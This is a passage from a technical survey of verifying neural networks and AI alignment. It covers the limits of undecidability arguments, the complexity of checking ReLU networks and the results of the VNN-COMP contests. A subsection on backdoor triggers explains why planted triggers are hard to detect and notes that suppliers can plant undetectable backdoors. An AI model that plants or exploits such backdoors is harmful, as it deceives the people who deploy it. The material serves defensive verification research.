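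This objection is correct, but on its own it is of little practical use to engineers. Melo and colleagues note that a single megabit of memory, about 125 kilobytes, allows 2^1,000,000 states, a number with more than 300,000 digits. They suggest that a limit of around 2^80 might be tractable. The computer doing the checking would also need to be larger than the one it checks. However, a proof may still be possible even when listing every state is not. Turing's proof about his factorial routine works by reasoning about each instruction, and it would be no longer for a computer with a thousand times the memory.

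Melo and colleagues accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, meaning that every output satisfies a given test. They propose to build systems only from parts that provably halt, such as the layers of a feed-forward network, and to combine them in ways that preserve this guarantee. If the system contains loops, a counter would force it into a final state after a set number of steps. A filter would then apply the test to each output and replace any that fails with a harmless default.

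Knowing that programs always halt is not enough to make their other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues write as if it were. For example, a program could take a whole number n, run some other program for n steps, and return 0 if that program has stopped by then and 1 if it has not. This program halts on every input, but it returns 0 for some n exactly when the other program stops, so no procedure can decide for all programs of this form whether they ever return 0. The inputs must also have a limited size. A network that takes L bits has 2^L possible inputs, and a procedure could try them all.

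The filter works as long as its test is a program that always finishes. For example, it can guarantee that a steering command stays within its range. But a filter for "brake whenever there is an obstacle" would have to recognise obstacles, which is the task the carmaker could not specify. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the test is the main difficulty in practice.

### The trilemma papers

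Two papers from 2026 argue that no verifier of AI systems can be sound, complete and tractable (fast enough to use) all at once. Agarwal defines tractable as having a running time that grows no faster than some power of the system's size. The first of the argument's two parts uses Rice's theorem for systems that can carry out any computation. For feed-forward networks, this part relies instead on how hard verification is to compute and on the widely held assumption that P differs from NP. It is correct, but it limits only verifiers that must succeed on every system in a large class.

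The second part is meant to hold regardless of the verifier's computing power. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs there are two systems, one aligned and one not, that behave identically on all of them. A fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, so it cannot tell the two apart. If it never approves a misaligned system, it must reject an aligned one.

But under the paper's definition, the verifier receives the system itself, not merely its answers. In the main example, a system has one parameter, θ, and outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal points out that test inputs below 0.04 or above 0.06 cannot distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06. More tests only narrow the gap, because for any finite set of tests, some value of θ slightly above 0.05 gives the same answers as θ = 0.05. But a verifier that reads θ and compares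 it with 0.05 is sound, complete and immediate. The second part of the trilemma therefore holds for a company that rents access to a model and sees only its answers, but not for a carmaker that has downloaded the file.

An experiment in the same paper illustrates the difference. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square, then bounded its output by interval arithmetic. This certified a box covering 49% of the square, which contains infinitely many inputs, but gave no answer for boxes covering 64% or more because the bounds were too loose. The 32 units divide the square into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each, so an ordinary computer could settle the question immediately by checking every piece. The paper nonetheless presents the experiment as confirmation of the trilemma.

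*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) assumes a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without restriction. Gumbau Mezquita cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem against the proposal to use only finite machines that halt. By this theorem, no procedure can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that safety is decidable for any one fixed finite structure, though perhaps only with an enormous amount of computation. The theorem applies only to a guarantee for all possible finite configurations. A manufacturer usually needs a guarantee just for the configurations it sells, and even statements about all sizes can often be proved by induction.

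The paper's newer result concerns updates. Suppose a fixed rule turns each version of a program into the next, and turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Then, under some technical conditions, no procedure can decide for every program whether the update will preserve its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting safety can be certified only once the system's behaviour has stopped changing.

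That conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem is about all programs and the conclusion is about one. For example, if each program prints a number, an update could add two to the number when it is even and make the program hang when it is odd. If "safe" means that the program always prints something, this update makes some safe programs unsafe, as the theorem requires. But a program that starts at 0 will print 2 after the first update, then 4, then 6. Its behaviour changes with every update, yet a one-line induction proves that it will always print something.

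Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, since a supervisor able to audit a fully general system would have to be equally general and would need its own supervisor. This argument doesn't account for proof checkers. A proof checker can be a short program that always halts, and it can check proofs about far more complicated programs, as long as someone else finds the proofs. Gumbau Mezquita does discuss requiring the AI to supply a proof before it acts, but objects that this would block some safe actions whose proofs are too complex. That is a real limitation on what the system may do, but it doesn't make the certificate less reliable.

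### Incompleteness arguments

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) looks at single decisions instead of whole programs. A string x records an input, the system's output and a policy, such as a minimum stopping distance. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A picture of random noise has high complexity because the shortest way to describe it is to list its pixels. The verifier is any fixed set of axioms that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list.

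Hasan proves that once n is large enough, the verifier can never prove a statement of the form "x complies with the policy and K(x) > n". If it could, a program could search through all proofs until it found one of such a statement, then print the x in it. This program contains only the axioms, the search routine and the number n, so its length is a constant plus roughly the logarithm of n, which is less than n when n is large. The program would then be a description of x shorter than n, which contradicts K(x) > n.

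The proof is correct, but the unprovable part of the statement is "K(x) > n". Gregory Chaitin's 1974 proof that such statements are unprovable for large n does not involve a policy. Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every complex decision that complies. If a policy requires a braking command to lie between 0 and 1, and a decision consists of a noisy picture and the command 0.4, the complexity of the record is huge, but proving compliance only requires comparing 0.4 with 0 and 1. More generally, whenever a program can check a policy in finite time, the steps of a successful check are a proof of compliance. Hasan's recommended remedy, attaching a proof to each decision for a fixed checker to verify, relies on this fact.

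In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be safe, trusted, and a general intelligence at once. They call a system safe if it never gives a false answer, although it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume that it is safe. They count it as a general intelligence if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

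In the simplest case, the system A checks whether programs always stop, and A itself always finishes. The proof constructs a program G that runs A on G's own text. G loops forever if A answers that G always stops, and otherwise G stops. A safe system can't answer that G always stops, because that would be false, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that G stops, but A can never report it.

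The human's advantage here has little to do with intelligence. It comes from using the premise that A is safe. A may well be able to prove that G stops if A is safe, but it can't use that premise about itself to answer that G stops. A second system that assumes A is safe could answer correctly about G, but it would fail on a version of G built around that second system. Panigrahy and Sharan note that adding another system moves the problem one step further without removing it, and that humans have limits too.

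The result still holds under a time limit, so assuming finite memory doesn't entirely remove it. For any number of steps T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program with a short proof that it doesn't stop within T steps, but A must either run for nearly T steps or answer "don't know". They also stress that these are worst cases and that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Each of the hard programs calls the system that is meant to check it. A car's braking software doesn't call its own verifier, so this construction gives no reason to think that the software lacks a proof of correctness.

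## How hard it is to check one fixed network

Checking every on/off pattern of its units answers the usual questions about a fixed ReLU network, but the number of patterns can double with each added unit. Complexity theory, which studies how the work of answering a question grows with the question's length, gives strong reasons to think that no sound and complete verifier is fast on every network, although many particular networks are easy to check.

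### NP, co-NP and completeness

Complexity theorists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length. The class P contains the yes/no questions that a fast method can answer. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a fast method can check.

Satisfiability is the standard example of a question in NP. A logical formula combines true/false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the question is whether some choice of values makes the formula true. With n variables there are 2^n choices, but anyone who has a correct one can confirm it by substituting the values.

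The class co-NP is the counterpart of NP in which every "no" answer has a short certificate. The question "Is this formula false for every choice of values?" is in co-NP, because a single choice that makes the formula true proves that the answer is "no."

A question is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a fast method can translate every other question in NP into it. (This is unrelated to a verifier being complete.) A fast method for any one NP-complete question, such as satisfiability, would therefore give fast methods for all of NP, and P would equal NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

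The basic question, called reachability, is whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output, where linear inequalities describe both. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) stated that this is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Verification is the opposite question, whether every allowed input avoids the forbidden outputs, so it is co-NP-complete. One bad input is a short proof that a property fails, but unless NP equals co-NP, any proof format that can be checked quickly leaves some true properties of networks without a proof of reasonable length.

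*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the 2017 argument. To show that reachability belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues had used the bad input as the certificate, without showing that some bad input is short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern, because linear programming can quickly check any given pattern.

The other gap was in the translation from logic to networks. Katz and colleagues used a small piece of network meant to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1, but it also accepts everything in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with one that computes |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also proved that reachability stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights take only three values (one negative,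 one positive and zero).

### A logical formula as a network

ReLU networks are hard to check because they can imitate logical formulas. The construction in Wurm (2026), *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, is simple enough to work through by hand. Take the formula

(a or b) and (not a or not b),

which is true when exactly one of a and b is true. It has two clauses, the parts in brackets, and each clause joins two literals, meaning variables or their negations. Wurm's clauses have three literals, but the construction works in the same way with two.

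Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A network also accepts inputs such as 0.7, so the construction has to make sure that these give no advantage. For the literal "a", with input z, the network computes

2ReLU(z − 1/2) − 2ReLU(z − 1).

The value for "a" is 0 until z reaches 1/2, rises in a straight line to 1 at z = 1, and stays there. For "not a", the network computes 2ReLU(1/2 − z) − 2ReLU(−z), which is 1 when z is 0 or less and falls to 0 at z = 1/2. The two values are never both above zero.

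For each clause, the network adds the values of the literals to get a sum s, then computes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which caps the sum at 1. The output is the total of these capped sums over all clauses.

| Inputs (a, b) | "a" | "b" | "not a" | "not b" | a or b | not a or not b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
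| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, at (0, 0) the literals of the clause "not a or not b" add up to 2, and ReLU(2) − ReLU(1) = 1. When every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of true clauses.

Fractional inputs never produce a higher output than the true/false inputs they round to. Rounding changes each input to 1 if it is above 1/2 and to 0 otherwise. If a clause is false after rounding, all its literals had the value 0 before rounding, so it added nothing to the output. Every other clause adds at most 1. The output therefore can't exceed the number of clauses that are true after rounding.

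The property "the output never exceeds 1.5" fails because the formula can be true, and the input (1, 0) is a counterexample. If we add the clauses "a or not b" and "not a or b", every choice of a and b breaks exactly one of the four clauses. The output then never exceeds 3, so a verifier asked whether it stays below 3.5 should answer yes.

With two variables, a four-row table is enough to prove this. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives a network of 1,201 units, but the table would need 2^100 rows. A sound and complete verifier that was fast on every network would also decide satisfiability quickly, so P would equal NP.

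The same network shows that checking local robustness is just as hard. Suppose the network's label is "yes" if the output exceeds the number of clauses minus 1/2, and "no" otherwise. When every input is 1/2, the output is 0, so the label is "no". It stays "no" for all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. This is local robustness with a distance of 1/2 in each input, and rescaling the inputs gives the same result for any other distance.

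### How the form of a property fixes its cost

Wurm's organising idea is that how hard a property is to check depends on its pattern of quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is". A ReLU unit is linear in both its on and off states, so a formula using only addition, comparison and multiplication by known numbers can describe the network, and the formula's length is proportional to the network's size. Putting quantifiers in front of the formula turns it into a statement about the network. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that the difficulty of deciding such statements depends on how many times "for every" and "there is" alternate.

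| Question about a ReLU network | Pattern | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Can an allowed input give a forbidden output? | there is an input | NP-complete |
| Is it locally robust? | for every input | co-NP-complete |
| Is it monotone? Does it satisfy non-interference? | for every pair of inputs | co-NP-complete |
| Does it have a backdoor trigger made from a finite list of pixel values? | there is a trigger such that, for every input | complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
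| Can faults in its stored weights cause a forbidden output? | there are weights and an input | complete for the existential theory of the reals |

Monotonicity and non-interference are as hard to check as robustness in this sense. They are no harder because a verifier can treat two linked copies of a network as one larger network. To see that they are no easier, let g be ReLU(output − (m − 1)), where m is the number of clauses. If no assignment makes the formula true, g is 0 everywhere. Otherwise, g is 1 at some inputs and 0 at others. If all the inputs are private, non-interference requires g to be constant, so it holds exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. For monotonicity, the network computes ReLU(g − t), where t is an extra input between 0 and 1. Wherever g is 1, raising t from 0 to 1 lowers the result from 1 to 0, so monotonicity fails if some assignment makes the formula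 true.

Wurm proves the same for a simple form of counterfactual fairness, in which a fixed linear rule swaps the protected attribute and the label must stay the same. Wurm also points out that people rarely want exact non-interference from a trained network, since almost every such network will violate it by a negligible amount. A more useful property requires only that, for every input from one group, some input from the other group gives nearly the same output. This property has two alternating quantifiers, which puts it within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, although nobody has proved that it is harder.

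#### Backdoor triggers

The polynomial hierarchy is a series of complexity classes with more and more alternations between "there exists" and "for all". NP and co-NP form its first level. Deciding whether a network has a trigger is on the second level. A trigger is a setting of the pixels in a fixed patch of the picture that makes the network give an attacker's chosen label whatever the rest of the picture shows. A proposed trigger is not a certificate that a fast method can check, because confirming that it works for every possible picture is already co-NP-complete.

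Wurm concludes that no method can settle the question with a number of robustness checks that grows only polynomially, unless the hierarchy collapses to a lower level, which most researchers think unlikely. The definition doesn't take intent into account. If the patch is big enough to show a lorry, a perfectly good vision model may report an obstacle every time. (Cryptographers have proved something different, that under standard assumptions a dishonest supplier can plant backdoors that no fast method detects.)

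Wurm's proof needs the pixel values to come from a finite list, and the two-variable network shows why. Let a be the patch and b the rest of the picture, and suppose the attacker wants a trigger that keeps the output below 1.5 for every b. Neither 0 nor 1 is a trigger, because the output is 2 when a = 0 and b = 1, and also when a = 1 and b = 0. But a patch of 0.5 is a trigger, because it makes both "a" and "not a" zero, so the output never exceeds 1.

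Tools that look for triggers often treat pixels as continuous numbers. Wurm suggests this could be why they sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. The explanation works best for patches with few possible values, such as black-and-white stickers. An ordinary pixel has 256 levels, and in this example level 127 is close enough to one half to work as a real trigger.

#### Faults in the stored weights

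Memory errors and imprecise hardware can change a network's weights after training. Wurm lets each stored weight take any value in a small interval around the intended one, and asks whether some choice of weights and allowed input produces a forbidden output. Because the weights are unknown, the network multiplies unknown numbers by each other, and linear methods no longer apply. The problem may therefore not be in NP, even though it asks only whether such weights and such an input exist.

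This happens even in a network of identity units, which pass on their weighted sums unchanged. With fixed weights, such a network is a single linear formula, which a fast method can check. Suppose instead that the input is 1 and that two weights, p and q, are uncertain, and that three units have the values p, q and pq. The forbidden outputs could be those where pq = 1 and q = 2p. The only positive solution is p = 1/√2 and q = √2. Both numbers are irrational, so their digits never end or repeat, and nobody can write them out as a certificate in the usual way.

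Wurm combines pieces like this one to prove that the question is complete for the existential theory of the reals. This class contains the questions that a fast method can turn into whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It includes NP and is probably larger. The result holds even if the intervals shrink as the network grows, so tighter tolerances don't remove the difficulty. The result requires some weights to serve two connections at once, as weights in image networks commonly do. How hard the question is when every weight serves only one connection is an open problem.

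The result matters most for analogue chips, where weights can drift continuously. On a digital chip, each stored weight has finitely many possible values, so a certificate can list the faulty weights along with the on/off pattern. This puts the question back in NP.

### Restrictions that help and restrictions that do not

Real networks are not arbitrary, but narrow layers alone do not make a network easy to check. Bournez and colleagues prove that reachability remains NP-complete when no layer has more than four units, as long as the network can be deep.

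For a narrow network that runs in a loop, reachability (whether the system can reach a given state) is undecidable without a time limit. With a limit, the difficulty depends on how we measure the length of the input. If a limit of 1,000 cycles adds 1,000 to the length, reachability is NP-complete. If it adds only the four digits needed to write the number, reachability is NEXP-complete. Certificates for NEXP-complete problems can be exponentially long, and mathematicians have proved, without assuming that P and NP differ, that no polynomial-time method solves these problems.

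Checking networks with smooth activation functions is still hard when a tolerance is allowed. Bournez and colleagues require a correct answer only when some output comes within a distance δ of the forbidden region or when all outputs stay more than 2δ away. This version of the problem avoids the doubts about decidability, but it is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and other common functions, even when no layer has more than six units.

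Limiting both the number of inputs and the number of layers makes checking easier. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and up to n units in each hidden layer has at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces, and a verifier can check them one by one, which is fast for fixed d and ℓ. With one hidden layer of 1,000 units, two inputs give around a million pieces, which is manageable. Twenty inputs allow up to about 10^60, and a camera picture has far more than twenty pixels. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that no method can do essentially better in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP which implies that satisfiability takes exponential time.

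#### Finite-precision numbers

The results above treat networks as functions of exact numbers, but computers round. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that reachability is still NP-complete for a network already stored in a particular number format, with linear inequalities as the specification. The certificate is a bad input, which can be checked by running the network with the format's own rounding rules. Accounting for rounding therefore doesn't move the problem into a harder complexity class.

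Alsmann and colleagues show that verification with finite precision is PSPACE-complete, as researchers sometimes describe it, only under two further conditions. PSPACE-completeness would be much worse, because PSPACE contains every question that can be answered with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and includes the entire polynomial hierarchy. The first condition is that the specification can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs. The second is that the number format is part of the question, with its width written in ordinary digits. Seven digits are then enough to ask about numbers a million bits long, so even one bad input can be too long to serve as a certificate.

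Henzinger and colleagues proved in 2021 that this version is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Alsmann and colleagues later proved that it is also in PSPACE for fixed-point numbers, and for floating-point numbers whose exponents have a constant size. For general floating-point numbers, it could be harder. But for a network in an ordinary 32-bit format, checking either kind of specification is NP-complete.

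### Worst cases, noise and easy networks

All of these results describe worst-case hardness. They show that, under the usual assumptions, no fast method can check every network, but they don't show that a typical trained network is hard to check. The networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles in weights that fit together precisely. Training would be unlikely to produce such a network by chance, so a little random noise in the weights might remove the difficulty.

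This hope has a good precedent. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, is extremely slow on some artificial examples but fast in practice. In 2004, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by showing that the method is fast on average if a little random noise is added to the numbers in a problem, even when an adversary chooses the problem.

Noise does not make exact verification easy in the same way. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) studies a setting where an adversary chooses a network and independent random noise is then added to every weight. Assuming that NP is not contained in BPP, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average for every network the adversary could choose. BPP is the class of questions that a fast method can answer with high probability by making random choices, so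 this assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1, when the noise has a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005.

The proof starts from Johan Håstad's result that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose m clauses can all be true together from formulas where every choice of values makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. Soltanalian turns such a formula into a network whose largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. A threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side. Adding noise to all the weights moves the output by less than about 0.009m on average. Both quantities grow in proportion to m, so the noise almost never changes the answer, however large the network is. If the second kind of formula had to have only one false clause,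 the margin would stay the same size while the effect of the noise grew, and the argument would fail for large networks.

Soltanalian stresses that the theorem does not predict how long a verifier will take on networks trained on real data. The theorem also covers only noise that is small compared with the weights. It rules out one general explanation of why verification should be easy, but not others.

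A large network can still be practical to check if few of its units matter for the property. Sälzer and Lange note that reachability has a fast method for networks with a bounded number of ReLU units, since the number of on/off patterns is then bounded too. In a large network, the number of patterns to check depends on how many units can switch between on and off within the allowed inputs. If only 20 can, there are at most about a million patterns, even if the network has a million units. Each of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks has 300 ReLU units and so up to 2^300 patterns, but Katz and colleagues proved several properties of them because their verifier could ignore many of the units.

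Developers can also design or train networks to be easy to check. For example, a network is monotone if every weight that multiplies an input or another unit's output is zero or positive. Anyone can confirm this by reading the weights, although deciding monotonicity for arbitrary ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. However, networks built this way can compute only convex functions, which rules out many useful ones. A less restrictive approach is to train the network so that few units switch near the training examples, which leaves a verifier with fewer patterns to consider. Both approaches depend on whoever trains the network, so a carmaker that downloads a finished vision model can measure how many of its units switch but must retrain or replace the model if too many do.

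## What neural network verifiers prove today

Verifiers can now settle many properties of trained networks within seconds or minutes, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. At the tools' 2026 annual contest, the winner settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The significance of that figure depends on how the tools work and which properties the problems cover.

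### Bounding one small network

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. It is true because y is the absolute value of x, which is at most 1. A verifier has to prove this from the weights.

Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. The output could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, but the intervals no longer contain any information about x.

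Linear relaxation keeps that information by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. Suppose a unit's weighted sum z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The graph of ReLU(z) is flat up to z = 0 and then climbs to u, so it never rises above the line that joins its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here l = −1 and u = 1 for both units, which gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels and the sum is exactly 1, which proves the property.

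Branch and bound also works, by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one. If x is at least 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, and y is again at most 1. Even interval arithmetic can prove the bound within each case.

Larger networks usually need linear relaxation and splitting together. A second small network shows why:

y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x again between −1 and 1.

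The network's output y rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. To bound y from above, a verifier needs a line above the first unit and a line below the second. The line above the first is 0.75(x + 1). Any line α(x − 0.5) with α between 0 and 1 lies below the second. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound on y is 1.5. With α = 0.75, x cancels and the bound is 1.125, the tightest these lines can give. The verifier can therefore prove that y never exceeds 1.2 but not that it never exceeds 1.1, although both are true.

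Splitting at x = 0 removes the gap. For negative x, the second unit is off and the first is at most 0.5. For positive x, the first unit equals x + 0.5 and the second is at least x − 0.5 (taking α = 1), so their difference is at most 1. If a case were still undecided, the verifier would keep splitting it until it had proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

### From the small example to working tools

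Most tools look for a counterexample before they try to prove a property. They start from a random allowed input and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that brings the network closest to breaking the property. If this search finds none, they compute bounds on the network's output and start splitting the problem into smaller cases.

The contest winner, α,β-CROWN, tightens its bounds by adjusting two sets of numbers. The α values are slopes, as above, and the β values build the conditions of each split into the bounds. It processes many cases at once on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT uses a technique from programs that solve logic puzzles. When it finds that a combination of on and off units is impossible, it records that combination and skips every later case that contains it.

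PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, which describe several quantities in terms of shared unknowns. In an example from *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019), two inputs are x₁ = 1 − ε₁/2 − ε₃/2 and x₂ = 1 + ε₁/2 + ε₂/2, where each ε lies between −1 and 1. Each input ranges from 0 to 2, so interval arithmetic bounds their sum by 4. When the zonotope expressions are added, ε₁ cancels and the sum is at most 3.

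By 2021, Albarghouthi could report bounds of these general kinds for networks with up to a million units in more than thirty layers. Nearly all of that work concerned the robustness of image classifiers.

A tool can split either the input range or the states of the units. Halving every input's range once gives 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, but 2^3072 for a network with 3,072 inputs, the number needed for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels. Tools therefore tend to split the input range when a network has few inputs and the unit states when it has many.

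### The annual contest

Researchers have held the contest every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a set of related problems forms a benchmark. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for an undecided problem, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

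*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes the 2025 main track, which had seven competing tools and 16 benchmarks. In July 2026, there were 13 tools and 24 benchmarks.

| Tool | Score 2025 (of 1,600) | Wrong 2025 | Score 2026 (of 2,400) | Settled 2026 (of 3,373) | Wrong 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 0 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
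| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 0 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 5 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 0 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 2 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | – | – | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | – | – | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 0 | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
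| SobolBox | 593.3 | 55 | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | – | – | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, is a new verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It beat all but one of the established verifiers and gave no wrong answers.

The 94% includes both proofs and counterexamples. Of the 3,164 problems that α,β-CROWN settled, 1,982 ended in a proof and 1,182 in a counterexample, so more than a third of the settled properties were false. Many of the problems are easy. SuperSimple, which its developer entered as a basic comparison, runs an attack, computes linear bounds and never splits, yet it settled 46%. Other benchmarks are artificially hard because their designers removed the problems that simple methods could solve. The winner's team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks. The winner's lead over the other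 tools may therefore be smaller on problems that weren't chosen for a contest.

One benchmark encodes 100 random logical formulas as ReLU networks, much as the hardness proofs do. Each formula has up to 100 variables, and half of the formulas are unsatisfiable. Four tools settled all 100, with time limits averaging about 100 seconds. This is compatible with worst-case hardness, since modern logic solvers also handle random formulas of this size easily. But it shows that the number of possible assignments, up to 2^100 here, is a poor guide to how much work verification takes.

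The number of wrong answers includes every claimed counterexample that failed the organisers' check. Those failures don't affect anyone who relies only on a tool's proofs. Agate's developer, for instance, traced invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. By contrast, SobolBox's developer describes its claims that a property holds as unsound, because the tool samples a network's outputs and treats the range it finds as the true range.

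The number of wrong answers also depends on which counterexamples the organisers accept as evidence against a claimed proof. Under the strict rule of 2025, SobolBox had 55 wrong answers, and PyRAT and NNV had none. When the organisers also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, to allow for rounding, SobolBox had 437, and PyRAT and NNV each had at least one.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

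People usually describe a network's size by its number of parameters, which are the weights and constants that training adjusts. The contest results do not follow this number.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
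| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but most of their weights are zero, and they have only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the square of possible inputs into small pieces and check each one. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, so their input space is also easy to split. When Katz and colleagues first checked properties of these networks in 2017, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties within a limit of 116 seconds each, and 47 of the properties were false.

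Low input dimension also makes these proofs more useful. A property of a collision-avoidance network can cover a range of distances, angles and speeds that an engineer can relate to a situation in the air. A typical property of an image classifier covers only tiny changes to one picture.

VGG16 has 138 million parameters, far more than any other network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties let a single pixel vary, and others let every pixel vary. If only one pixel can vary, the problem has very few dimensions, however large the picture is. Most units deep in the network also receive nearly the same sum whatever that pixel's value, so few of them can switch. Letting more pixels vary, or letting each vary more, allows more units to switch. The 18 proofs show that particular changes to particular pictures do not alter the label, which is much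 weaker than showing that the network is correct.

The properties that verifiers prove can be very narrow. In a benchmark for indoor robots, 100 networks must keep the right label when the camera moves by a distance of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. α,β-CROWN proved this for 93 of them.

The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates the effect of units that can switch. Its software rewrites a network to have more of these units while computing exactly the same function. The property to be proved also stays the same, but the new network is harder to verify.

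The type of unit also affects what verifiers can prove. The traffic-sign classifiers round many of their internal values to −1 or 1, so a tiny change in a sum can flip a value from one to the other, and straight-line bounds fit such a jump poorly. No tool proved any of the 45 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, and the other nine remain open.

Training for verification helps but has a drawback. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that rewards tight interval bounds, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per picture. The most accurate results for three levels of change are below. "Proved" means that the label is correct and no allowed change alters it.

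| Pictures and allowed change per pixel | Correct | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes), 2 of 255 levels | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 levels | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1 of 255 levels | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

A smaller network for the first setting was less accurate but easier to verify. It got 83.5% of the pictures right and had proofs for 66.0%. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of the pictures, which accounts for well under half of the gap between those two figures. Most of the rest must be pictures where an allowed change does alter the label, so a faster verifier would not help with them.

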